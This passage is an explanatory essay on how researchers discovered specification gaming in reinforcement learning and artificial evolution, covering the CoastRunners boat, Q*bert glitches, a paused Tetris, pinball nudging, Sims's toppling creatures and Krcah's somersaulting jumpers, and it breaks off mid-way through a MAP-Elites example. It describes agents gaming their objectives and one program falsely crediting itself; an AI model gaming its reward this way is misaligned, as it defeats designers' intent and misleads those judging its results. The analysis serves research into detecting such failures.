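# How specification gaming was discovered in classical reinforcement learning and artificial evolution

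## What specification gaming is and what counts as discovering it

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving what the designer intended. It occurs where engineers express an objective as a number and have a computer search for ways to raise it. One entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list of such cases, describes Eurisko, an early 1980s program that collected points by falsely listing itself as the author of valuable items. Most entries come from reinforcement learning and artificial evolution, and involve game-playing programs, simulated robots and computer-generated designs.

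How anyone found out is a different matter from what the program did, and the written record is much thinner on it.

### A robot scored on distance

Suppose an engineer wants to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program that acts is called the agent, and the rule it learns for choosing its actions is called the policy. Here, the policy determines how the joints move at each moment, given the sensor readings. The reward function is the rule that gives the agent its numerical reward, which could be the distance the robot has just moved forward at each time step. If x(t) is the robot's position at step t, the reward is x(t+1) − x(t), and over a run of T steps the rewards add up to x(T) − x(0), the distance from start to finish. One run of a policy in its environment is called a rollout, which the engineer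 can record and watch. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that later rollouts receive more reward.

An evolutionary algorithm reaches the same result by breeding. It tests a population of controllers, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The fitness function scores the candidates and so determines which ones reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) also uses the legged robot as its standard example. Each robot is scored by how far it walks before it falls, and those that walk farthest reproduce.

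The formula x(T) − x(0) measures only the change in position. It leaves out everything else that "walk" means, such as using legs, so sliding, rolling and toppling forwards also score for the distance they cover. Training can also run to many thousands of rollouts, most of which nobody watches, so from day to day the engineer just sees the score rise.

### Wrong objectives and faulty simulators

The usual definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind. In its leading example, designers wanted a robotic arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead turned the red block upside down, which also raised the bottom face and was easier than picking the block up and placing it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would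 have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block. Those conditions are easy to miss until one has seen the flip.

Sometimes the mistake is in how the reward adds up. The public list includes a simulated bicycle from 1998 whose agent was rewarded for progress towards a goal but not penalised for moving away from it, so it learned to circle the goal in a stable loop. The walking robot would have the same problem if the engineer rewarded forward movement and ignored backward movement. It could rock ten centimetres forward and ten back, earning ten centimetres' worth of reward per cycle indefinitely without getting anywhere. Under the original formula, a step back cancels a step forward, so rocking earns nothing. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point about reward shaping, which means adding small rewards along the way to make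 a task easier to learn. These rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means, roughly, that they track the change in some quantity attached to the agent's situation, so that returning to the starting point cancels any reward gained since leaving it.

Both of those exploits would earn reward even if the simulated physics were sound. A different kind of exploit depends on faulty physics. In 2019, a programmer called Code Bullet published a video of a simulated figure learning to walk. The figure pushed one leg into the other and slid along the ground. Rewarding movement was a reasonable enough choice, but the simulator was at fault because it let two solid legs occupy the same space and then generated spurious forces that propelled the figure.

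Lehman and colleagues separate two kinds of case. They use "misspecified fitness functions" for cases where the experimenter asked for the wrong thing. Cases where evolution exploits a software or hardware bug that nobody knew about are "unintended debugging". Krakovna and colleagues group the two together. They regard the simulator as part of the specification, so a designer who wrongly assumes that the physics is right has misspecified the task just as much as one who rewards the wrong face of a block. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes a similar view. It counts the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm as parts of the specification, and attributes the fault to the gap between what the designer intended and what they implemented.

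That is a sensible way to assign responsibility. The narrower division is more useful for explaining how people discover specification gaming, because different checks catch the two kinds. A robot that gains distance by toppling forwards would do the same on a real floor and keep its score, so no improvement to the simulator will expose it. Somebody has to remember that the robot was meant to walk. The sliding figure would lose its thrust in a better physics engine, so a careful enough test would catch it even if the tester had no view on how the figure should move.

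Surprise doesn't show whether a solution is a fault. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, and which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Both were unexpected ways of raising a score, but they place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum. They concede that there is no objective way to draw the line between them, and that someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm works may be pleased to see it find a loophole. Identifying specification gaming therefore always involves a judgement about what the designer intended. The system need not have any idea of that intent. A reader commenting on Krakovna's original blog post objected that "gaming" suggests a machine that knows what the user wants and defies it. That is a fair objection to the word, but the definition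 requires only that the system score highly without doing what the designer wanted.

### First signal, explanation step and four routes

"Discovery" covers two events. The first signal is the observation that first made someone suspect that something was wrong. The explanation step is the later observation or test that showed what the exploit was. An exploit is a loophole or bug that lets a system gain score without doing the intended task. The explanation may come seconds or months after the first signal, and it may never be complete. In 2018, an agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* learned to make a key reappear after it had been used up. The public list attributes this to a flaw in the emulator, the software that imitates the old console, but adds that it may be an intentional feature of the game. Watching a recording is enough to see the key reappear, but not to tell whether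 that is a fault.

A person can get a signal or an explanation in broadly four ways, and the walking robot illustrates all of them.

An engineer can spot specification gaming by watching a rollout. If a robot is lying on its side with its legs locked together and gliding across the floor, even someone without training can see the problem. Ha and Schmidhuber seem to have found one exploit this way in 2018. Their agent practised dodging fireballs inside a learned imitation of a video game, and they reported noticing that in some rollouts it moved so that the monsters never fired. Their wording suggests, but doesn't explicitly state, that they were watching.

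Researchers can notice an implausible number without watching the behaviour that produced it. For example, a log might show that a robot travelled forty metres in ten seconds when its motors could not have moved it five. A perfect score on a problem that should be hard also makes an experienced reader of logs suspicious. Such numbers are more useful for raising suspicion than for confirming it, since many different faults could produce the same forty metres.

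The engineer can also read the solution itself, such as the evolved program, the network's weights or the circuit diagram. Reading might show that the robot's controller sends out one fixed rhythm of joint commands and ignores its sensors. This is slow work, and people mostly do it when they already have a reason to, so it is more likely to explain specification gaming than to give the first sign of it. It can do both when someone examines a successful design simply to learn how it works.

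The last way to discover specification gaming is to change the conditions or the hardware. The engineer reruns the robot with a finer time step in the physics, tilts the floor, or builds the machine and runs it. If the score collapses, the solution relied on something the designer had not meant to be part of the task, though the collapse alone does not identify what. A score that survives does not rule out specification gaming, as the toppling robot showed.

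In practice, these routes overlap. For example, someone notices an odd number, watches the recording, and then reads the code. We count a case as well documented if the account shows which came first.

### Two records and what they leave out

Much of what outsiders know about the older cases comes from two compilations. For the first, Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection covering the work of more than 50 researchers. It appeared in 2018 and was formally published in 2020. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the stories are first-hand, and Lehman and colleagues describe the paper as fact-checked. They worried that the stories would be lost or distorted, because researchers had been passing them on by word of mouth, as comic relief in talks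 and at conferences. Only two of the paper's four categories, misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging, are directly about gaming. The other two cover evolution exceeding the experimenter's expectations and evolution arriving at solutions also found in nature. The organisers were collecting surprises, which affected the kinds of cases they included.

The other compilation is the public list that Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and the first author of the 2020 post, started in April 2018. She merged several existing collections into one spreadsheet and invited readers to submit more examples through a form. To be included, a behaviour had to be clearly a hack and not merely a poor solution, according to a March 2026 copy of her blog post in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*. The list began with 30 entries. Krakovna and colleagues counted around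 60 in April 2020, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reported around 70. Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment We Came up with by Looking* (August 2026) still drew its examples from the list and pointed readers to "dozens more" there.

The two records are not independent. Of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, 14 list the Lehman collection as their source or credit it for the example, so a story that appears in both often comes from a single account.

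The list also has no field for how an example was discovered. That copy has eight columns: title, description, video or image, authors, original source, a link to it, the person or page credited for the example, and a link for that. A later third-party copy, which carries the title of a related list, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries and separates the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal, but it has no field for how anyone noticed the behaviour either. A few of the older descriptions mention discovery in passing. The entry on digital organisms that "play dead" under test includes the phrase "Once he discovered this", without saying how he did.

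Tidying the entries tends to remove even these traces. The older copy quotes Ha and Schmidhuber's "We noticed"; the later one keeps only the statement that an agent exploits a learned model. For a text generator that produced obscene prose, the older copy quotes the researchers' explanation, that a code change had flipped the sign of the reward, and the later copy drops it. One entry in the later copy is wrong. The older copy describes a game about evolving creatures in which the programmer had to remove a strategy of gaining energy by suffocation. Under the same heading, the later copy describes animals that bred in order to eat their young, which belongs to a different simulation, from 1994. The mistake may be the copyist's and not Krakovna's.

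The list still serves its purpose, which is to show how many ways an objective can fail, but a summary is weak evidence about discovery, even when it comes from the person who was there. One entry quotes a tweet from someone who attached a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for speed and for not hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back. The tweet gives the objective, the behaviour and the explanation, but not what the owner noticed first. He very probably saw the robot reversing around the room, but he might have heard it hitting the furniture or wondered why the bumper count had dropped to zero.

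Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning the outcome, and ask readers to make allowances for experimenters who failed to foresee an exploit. The same bias affects judgements about detection. Once an exploit has been explained, it seems obvious, and it is easy to imagine how somebody noticed it. If the primary account doesn't describe how it was noticed, the accurate entry for the first signal is "not recorded".

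## Game agents: the CoastRunners boat and the Q*bert score

Probably the best-known case of specification gaming involves a boat in the video game *CoastRunners*. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short post from December 2016. The entry for its first signal is "not recorded".

### A boat that circled a lagoon

OpenAI had included *CoastRunners* in an internal benchmark of reinforcement learning systems on racing games. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that this score would reflect how well a player raced.

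The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It did not need to finish the course to score, on average, 20 percent higher than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally could not have earned as much.

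Hypothetical numbers can illustrate why circling scores more than finishing the race. Suppose the course has 30 targets worth 100 points each and takes 120 seconds to finish. A boat that hits every target and crosses the line scores 3,000 points, and its race is over. Suppose the three lagoon targets take 10 seconds to reappear. A boat that circles once every 10 seconds scores 300 points a lap, or 3,600 points over 12 laps in the same 120 seconds, which is 20 percent more. Circling faster would not raise the score, because the boat would return before the targets had reappeared.

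With these numbers, a bonus for finishing would only partly fix the problem. If the game allowed four minutes, the best plan would be to circle for two minutes and then race for two, because each lap of circling adds 300 points however large the bonus is.

OpenAI does not say whether someone first noticed the loophole from the score or from the replay, and the post's phrase "it turned out" fits either. The score seems less likely, though this is an inference. A laboratory hopes for a result 20 percent above human players, and the score alone does not show whether the boat was racing well or going in circles.

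A few seconds of the replay were enough to show what the boat was doing. Anyone who knows what a race is can see at normal speed, without special training, that the behaviour is wrong. The boat also repeats the same loop, so if a lap takes 10 seconds, any 10-second clip contains the whole exploit. To understand why the boat circles, the viewer only needs to be told that points come from hitting the targets.

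One remedy OpenAI proposes also relies on the misbehaviour being obvious. Clark and Amodei suggest that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's runs might have stopped it from circling. That is plausible for a boat race, where the person giving feedback can tell good behaviour from bad at a glance.

### Which rollouts anyone could watch

In 2016 and 2017 many researchers ran their experiments in OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that gave agents a common interface to games and simulated robots. Packt's *Extra Gym functionality*, an extract from a textbook, describes the toolkit's Monitor, which wrote information about an agent's performance to a file and could also record video, so that people could later watch what the agent had done. Until the end of August 2017, users could upload the results to the Gym website and see how their agent ranked against other people's.

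By default, Monitor recorded only a small fraction of episodes (full games from start to finish). The schedule is still in the code of Gymnasium, the toolkit that succeeded Gym. It records episodes whose numbers are perfect cubes (0, 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on) up to episode 1,000, then every thousandth episode. This makes 10 videos in the first 1,000 episodes and 19 in the first 10,000.

The schedule therefore records most often at the start of training, when the policy still performs poorly, and least often later, when the policy has become good enough to exploit something. Users could override this schedule, and an answer in the forum thread *OpenAI gym Monitor wrapper only generates JSON data instead of video recordings* gives the setting that records every episode. The current documentation, Gymnasium's *Recording Agents*, describes recording every episode when evaluating a trained agent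 and periodically during training.

Clark and Amodei do not describe how they recorded the boat, which they trained in a different OpenAI system called Universe. Occasional videos would still have revealed the circling, because almost any video of the trained policy would have shown it. Sparse recording is much less reliable when an exploit works only some of the time. If 8 rollouts in 30 contain the exploit, as in the next case, there is a 73 percent chance that one randomly chosen video will not show it, and about a 39 percent chance that none of three will.

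### Nearly a million points in Q\*bert

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the player completes a level by changing all of them without being caught by enemies. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter of the University of Freiburg used the Atari version as one of eight games to test whether a very basic evolution strategy from the 1970s could match the more specialised one that OpenAI had recently applied to Atari games.

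An evolution strategy is an evolutionary algorithm that improves one current candidate by trying out many random variations of it. Here the candidate was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable parameters, which took in the screen and chose the joystick movement. In each round, the algorithm made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to the parameters of each, and played one game with each copy. It ranked the copies by score, kept the best 50, and moved the current network towards a weighted average of them:

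θ_new = θ + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θ is the list of parameters, σ sets the size of the noise, and ε_j is the noise that produced the j-th best copy. The weight w_j is proportional to log(50.5) − log(j), so the best copy counts almost 400 times as much as the fiftieth. The weights depend only on rank, so a copy that comes first by a million points gets the same weight as one that comes first by ten.

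Two of the researchers' choices left room for exploits. They let each episode continue after the agent lost a life so that it could learn strategies spanning several lives. They also kept large rewards at full size instead of clipping them as other researchers sometimes do. They report that agents in some games then pursued high-scoring behaviour at the expense of the main objective.

One of the two notable *Q\*bert* solutions was a suicide loop. The agent collected some points, stopped trying to complete the level, and then repeatedly jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was right next to it. Each time, the enemy jumped after it and died.

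The accounts differ on why this worked. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points from the kill to gain another. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, call it a known bug and write that the game did not count the jump as a lost life. A player called FujiSkunk supports the second account in an AtariAge forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), describing the same trick and reporting that it works every time and that the death "won't count against you". The agent was exploiting a programming error if the game failed to deduct the life, but badly balanced rules if the points earned it a new one.

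The other solution used a bug that the researchers had not known about. The agent completed the first level normally and then hopped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The cubes blinked and the agent rapidly gained points, but the game did not move on to the second level. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the state-of-the-art score from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

The million-point score reflects a time limit, and it would apparently have kept rising with a longer one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues stopped every game after 25,000 decisions. The agent made one decision every four frames, which gives the cap of 100,000 frames that Lehman and colleagues mention, or about 28 minutes of play at 60 frames a second.

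The game's on-screen counter did not show the agent's full score. It resets to zero after 99,999, so a score of nearly a million rolls it over about nine times. The researchers got the full total by adding up the rewards the agent received at each step.

### What the Freiburg team noticed first

The team trained three networks on *Q\*bert* with their basic method and tested each over 30 rollouts. After the full training time, the average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The first network's scores had a spread of plus or minus 433,050, which is larger than their average. Scores in this game don't go below zero, so a spread that wide suggests a few very high scores among many low ones. Of the 30 rollouts, 22 scored low, although all 30 used the same network and differed only in their starting conditions.

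Even so, Chrabaszcz and colleagues never state that they noticed the score before they watched the agent play. They introduce their account of the agents' behaviour with the phrase "visual inspection", and the account also covers games with unremarkable scores. In *Seaquest*, their agent dived to the bottom of the sea, shot left and right, and died because it did not respond to running out of oxygen. In *Enduro*, it held its car in the middle of the road and bounced off rivals. They evidently watched ordinary solutions as well as record-breaking ones, and could have found the blinking pyramid that way. The paper shows that they learned what the agent was doing by watching it, but not whether the score or the recording first alerted them. It was probably the score, since a fortyfold jump is hard to miss.

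The three Freiburg researchers write that the game fails to advance "for a reason unknown to us". On the AtariAge forum, one player tried to reproduce the glitch, failed, and wondered whether the emulator was causing it. By the end of March 2018 another player, gsampson35, had reproduced it by following the agent's pattern, pausing for a split second when the level ends, and then moving, while staying on the bottom two rows. A video showed this working on a real console, so the emulator was not the cause. In August 2018 people in the thread were still hoping that someone would trace the cause in the game's code. The Atari Compendium, which catalogues bugs in Atari games, now lists the "glitched pyramid" under the three researchers' names.

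Lehman and colleagues add that even the original developers of *Q\*bert* had been unaware of the bug, but they note that those developers had made a different version, which greatly weakens the claim. In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, agreed that the behaviour "doesn't look right", but he was not familiar with the Atari version's code and had no particular reason to know about a bug in it. He doubted that the arcade machine would do the same.

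The BBC also reported that no human player was believed to have found the tricks, but FujiSkunk remembered setting off the glitch several times over the years by tugging at the joystick during the end-of-level bonus. The player had seen it often enough to know that it was a bug, but had usually died soon afterwards and never noticed the extra points. This recollection was prompted by the agent's video, so it is not strong evidence. It is believable, however, because a player who sees the pyramid behaving strangely is trying to stay alive and has little reason to watch the score. Researchers reading a table of results would notice the unusual score, but they would have to open a recording to see the glitch that produced it.

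### A Tetris game that stayed paused

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. The program played *Tetris* by leaving it paused, which is easy to notice without a table of results. It used neither reinforcement learning nor evolution, but it did pursue an unusual numerical objective. Murphy played each game briefly while recording the console's 2,048 bytes of memory. The program then looked for bytes, or ordered lists of bytes, whose values tended to go up during his play.

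The ordering works like a dictionary's. In *Super Mario Bros.*, going from world 1, level 4 to world 2, level 1 counts as an increase, because the world number takes priority over the level number. The program found a collection of such orderings, and its objective was, in effect, to increase whatever had increased while Murphy was playing. It tried many sequences of button presses in an emulator and chose the ones that raised these values.

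The program played *Super Mario Bros.* quite well and *Tetris* very badly. In *Tetris*, placing a piece earns a few points, which the program probably counted as progress, so it stacked pieces as quickly as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

Murphy could explain much of this from *Bubble Bobble*, where the program also paused when things looked bad. It could pause because he had pressed Start himself to get through the opening menus, which made the button one of its available moves. Once it waited for about a thousand frames until one of its randomly generated plans looked promising, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspects that a paused game still registered as modest progress because some bytes, such as the one tracking the position in the music, kept increasing. In *Tetris*, with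 the stack at the top of the screen, waiting could not produce a better plan.

He does not describe noticing the pause, but he almost certainly did so by watching, because he had no benchmark score to doubt. The program output a list of button presses that the emulator could replay exactly, and he published the results as videos because they were fun to watch.

While writing the paper, Murphy reread the code and found a mistake in how the program weighted its objectives. Each objective's weight should have been its value at the end of his recording minus its value at the start. The code in effect took the starting value to be zero, so an objective that stayed at 0.9 throughout received a weight of 0.9 when it should have received zero. Murphy had seen the program play badly, but bad play has many possible causes, and watching it had not revealed this one. He had already spent a long time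 tuning the search procedure. Correcting the weights made the program play far better.

### Pinball without flippers

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a pinball agent that is much harder to catch by eye. The agent, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari's *Video Pinball*, scored above human level. The game lets players nudge the table to steer the ball, but penalises them with a "tilt" if they overdo it. The agent played by nudging alone and ignored the flippers, the paddles at the bottom that are supposed to keep the ball in play.

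The agent first steered the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. It then moved the ball to the left and sent it back and forth across a scoring switch indefinitely, without setting off a tilt. On a real machine, a few strong shoves would probably have ended the game.

The agent never uses the flippers, but to a casual viewer this still looks like a good game of pinball because the ball keeps moving and the score keeps rising. A missing action is easier to overlook than a boat on fire. Someone who knew pinball and watched for a minute or two would probably notice.

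Lapuschkin and colleagues had another source of evidence, which was a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the network's choice. The network estimates the long-term reward of each possible action and normally takes the highest. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the estimate for the chosen action and shares it out backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a portion. The rule for passing relevance from the neurons j in one layer to a neuron i in the layer before is

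R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

where z_ij is the amount that neuron i contributed to neuron j. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two others, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. In this basic form, nothing gets lost on the way, so the pixels' portions add up to the original estimate.

The paper contains two accounts of the discovery. In the main text, the heatmaps come first. After long training, they concentrated on a few pixels around the high-scoring switches and no longer followed the flippers, and a "subsequent inspection" of the games revealed the nudging. The appendix starts with the surprising style of play and then uses the heatmaps to analyse it more closely. These accounts put the events in different orders, and the paper doesn't establish which is correct. The main text's account makes the heatmap method look more useful,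 which is a reason to treat that account with some caution.

The score showed only that the agent was very good. A viewer could see the ball's path and the idle flippers on the screen, but could not tell whether the agent was still monitoring the flippers in case of trouble. The heatmaps showed that the flippers had no noticeable influence on the network's decisions. They also showed what governed the switch from right to left. While the ball was going through the right-hand pipe, relevance fell on the icons at the bottom of the screen that change with each pass. After the fourth pass, it shifted to the left-hand pipe, which suggests that the agent was using the icons to count passes.

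A simple log of the agent's actions would have revealed the reliance on nudging more cheaply. It would not have revealed the counting.

It is debatable whether this is specification gaming. Lapuschkin and colleagues call it a loophole and compare it to cheating, but they also accept that the agent followed the rules and that such play is "certainly fine" in an Atari game. Nudging is a legitimate part of pinball, and the programmers included it on purpose. The argument for calling the agent's play gaming is that the programmers presumably meant the tilt penalty to keep nudging secondary to the flippers, but made it too lenient.

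The same researchers found a more troubling fault in an agent that played *Breakout*, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Late in the game, if the agent lost a ball while the paddle was away from the centre, it would not launch another. In normal operation this would not have lasted long, because the software replaced 10 percent of the agent's actions with random ones, and one of these eventually launched the ball. When the researchers switched the randomness off, the game froze. The heatmaps showed that the network was no longer tracking the paddle, which was stuck half out of sight at the edge of the screen while the agent kept trying to move it further in the same direction. The result looks much like Murphy's paused *Tetris*, but that pause held off a defeat and probably kept some of the program's numbers rising. The *Breakout* agent had broken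 down and gained nothing by standing still.

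## Simulated creatures that fell, somersaulted and walked on their elbows

In 1994, Karl Sims, at the computer company Thinking Machines, evolved simulated creatures made of rigid blocks connected by joints. Each creature had a small network that took input from its sensors and applied forces at the joints. Sims's evolutionary algorithm varied the blocks and the network together, so a creature could raise its score through its body shape as well as its movement, whereas a game agent can only press the buttons its designers give it.

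### Towers that fell over

Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land. His fitness function was average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, according to a paper he co-wrote with Lehman and others. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted, which carried them further.

Falling scored well because the centre of a tall body moves a long way when it topples. Suppose a uniform tower of height L topples about its foot and then lies still. Its centre starts directly above the foot and ends up L/2 to one side, so its average velocity over ten seconds is L/20. A four-metre tower scores 0.2 metres per second and an eight-metre tower scores 0.4, without moving a joint. If the tower goes end over end and lands flat a second time, its centre has moved 3L/2, which triples the score. A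 mutation that lengthens a block is also much more likely to arise than a set of mutations that makes several joints move in the right order.

To stop creatures from scoring by falling over, Sims let each one collapse before he started measuring. He first ran the simulation with no friction and no muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at its lowest height. A frictionless floor cannot push a body sideways, so a creature that starts at rest sinks straight down and gains no ground. A tower on a broad enough base would presumably stay standing and could still push itself over later. In water, some creatures gave one push at the start and then coasted, so Sims gave more weight to speed in the final part of the test. The same weighting on land would reward a late fall more than an early one.

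There is no record of what first alerted Sims to the exploit. He inspected the most successful creatures from each run, and a toppling tower is easy to spot, so he may have noticed it by watching. He could not have watched every trial. A run of 100 generations with 300 creatures in each involves up to 30,000 trials, which would take about 83 hours to watch at ten seconds each. His computer finished such a run in about three hours. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, his web page about the project, mentions a reel of "bloopers" showing unexpected methods of cheating. So he had footage of some exploits, but he could have recorded it after a score made him suspicious.

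### Free energy from the simulator

Unlike the falling towers, some of Sims's swimming and jumping creatures moved in ways no real body could, because they benefited from errors in the simulated physics.

His simulator first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short time step. The resulting error grows with the speed of the motion. For a block bouncing on a frictionless spring, each step multiplies the energy by

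1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of oscillations per second. The energy should stay constant. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a block that oscillates once a second gains about 4 percent in that second. A block that oscillates ten times a second ends the second with about 50 times the energy it started with.

The same kind of error helped Sims's creatures, although they were more complicated than a block on a spring and real swimmers lose energy to the water. Creatures that quickly twitched small body parts swam at unrealistic speeds. The version Sims published used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the time step accordingly.

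The jumping creatures benefited from a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare the creatures to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers". Sims concluded that evolving creatures will inevitably exploit any bug that leaks energy, including rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical.

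There is no record of how he noticed either bug. The twitching and sudden leaps must have looked odd, but he may have noticed the odd scores first. He was selecting for speed and height, though, so up to a point he was hoping for high scores.

Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a related problem in 2013 with simulated soft robots. *Virtual, squishy creatures evolve to run using evolutionary algorithms* (2013), a news article about the work, describes how the Cornell University team's creatures evolved muscle-like features and a range of gaits. Each body was made of soft cells. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable.

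Lehman and colleagues describe creatures that evolved bodies of only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between one step and the next without the simulator detecting a collision. When it detected the overlap, it pushed the cells back up with a corrective force, and the creatures vibrated and drifted swiftly across the floor.

A simplified model shows how much the time step matters. Suppose a cell reaches the ground at speed v just after the simulator has checked for collisions. If the next check comes after a time Δt, the cell may by then be a distance vΔt below the surface. If the ground pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, the cell receives up to

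½k(vΔt)²

of energy that came from nowhere. Doubling the time step quadruples this amount. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the way the simulator calculated the time step.

The account also does not include what first alerted the team to this exploit. A blob that slides along while trembling would probably look wrong to most people, although many soft robots look strange even when the physics is sound. A results file would have shown an unusually small body and perhaps an unusually high speed, so the team could have found the exploit without watching the simulation.

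### A somersault that scored as a jump

The order of events is much clearer for Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator in 2008. He wanted creatures that could jump as high as possible, and his first fitness function was the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of mass:

F₁ = max over t of z(t)

where z(t) is the height of the centre of mass at time t. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. It also occasionally produced tall towers that did not move at all. If a 15-centimetre creature has its centre halfway up, its best height is 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 centimetres. A uniform tower 29 centimetres tall gets the same score by standing still.

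Krcah then changed the fitness function to follow the block that was closest to the ground at the start:

F₂ = max over t of h_k(t)

where k is that block and h_k(t) is its distance from the ground. A motionless tower scores nothing under this rule, because its lowest block never leaves the floor.

Krcah was surprised to find in the numerical results that some creatures were extremely tall and seemed to have improved their jumps nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each creature had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air.

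The foot of a pole of length L starts at height zero and rises to about L when the creature is upside down. The creature therefore scores about L without jumping. If the tenfold improvement was over the earlier 7-centimetre jumps, a pole of about 70 centimetres would be enough to produce it.

The heavy head also makes the somersault cheap. Let c be the distance from the foot to the creature's centre of mass, so that the centre starts at height c and ends at about L − c. For a creature of mass m, with gravity g, turning over releases

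mg(2c − L)

of energy, which is positive whenever the centre of mass is in the upper half of the body. With the centre four fifths of the way up, the fall releases 0.6mgL. A creature that jumped to height L would have to supply mgL with its own muscles.

The loophole existed because the block was chosen only once, at the start. A better rule would measure the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment and take the maximum. An upside-down pole resting on its head would then score about zero, because its head would be the lowest part. In 1994, Sims had scored jumping by the maximum height of a creature's lowest part, which may have been the same rule.

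Krcah had some reason to be wary of tall bodies, since towers had already defeated the purpose of his first fitness function. Even so, the second set of numbers could have come from a tall creature that jumped extremely well, and he had to watch the creature to find out that it didn't.

### An arm that took five times as long

An unexpectedly poor result can also be suspicious. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, to a target point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long.

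They watched the arm and found that its main motor was completely disabled, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and the inertia swung the whole robot round. It repeated this until it reached the target. Presumably the slow stroke was too gentle to turn the base the wrong way, while the fast one had enough momentum to turn it the right way.

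Lehman and colleagues include this among their stories about bugs, but it isn't specification gaming. The bug made the task harder, and the arm got its score by reaching the target, as intended. Anyone who checked only the final performance would have missed the bug, because the arm worked. Moriarty and Miikkulainen noticed it because they knew how long the same task had taken before.

In both Krcah's experiment and this one, researchers noticed an odd number and then found the explanation by watching the simulation. That order suits experiments with too many candidates to watch. Watching was enough because the cause was visible in the movement of the whole body. However, both accounts come from a collection of stories about surprises, which appeared ten years after Krcah's work and 22 years after the arm experiment. A puzzling number followed by a comical video makes a good story, and retelling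 may have made the sequence neater than it was.

### A cell that should have been empty

There is more than one account of how researchers found a robot walking on its elbows. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. They first used simulation to build a map of thousands of ways to walk. When damage slowed the robot, it tried gaits from the map until it found one that still worked.

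The map has six dimensions, one for each leg. Each dimension is the fraction of time that the leg's foot touches the ground, recorded as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, or cells. A gait that keeps every foot on the ground about half the time goes in one cell, and a gait that never uses the left front foot goes in another. Each cell holds the fastest gait of its type found so far.

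An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites fills the cells. It starts with 400 random controllers, each a list of 36 numbers that set the size and timing of the joint movements. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a controller from the map at random and copy it, giving each number a 5 percent chance of changing.
2. Simulate the new controller for five seconds. Its score is the distance the robot moves in the required direction.
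3. Use the record of foot contacts to work out which cell it belongs in.
4. Store it there if the cell is empty or holds a controller with a lower score.

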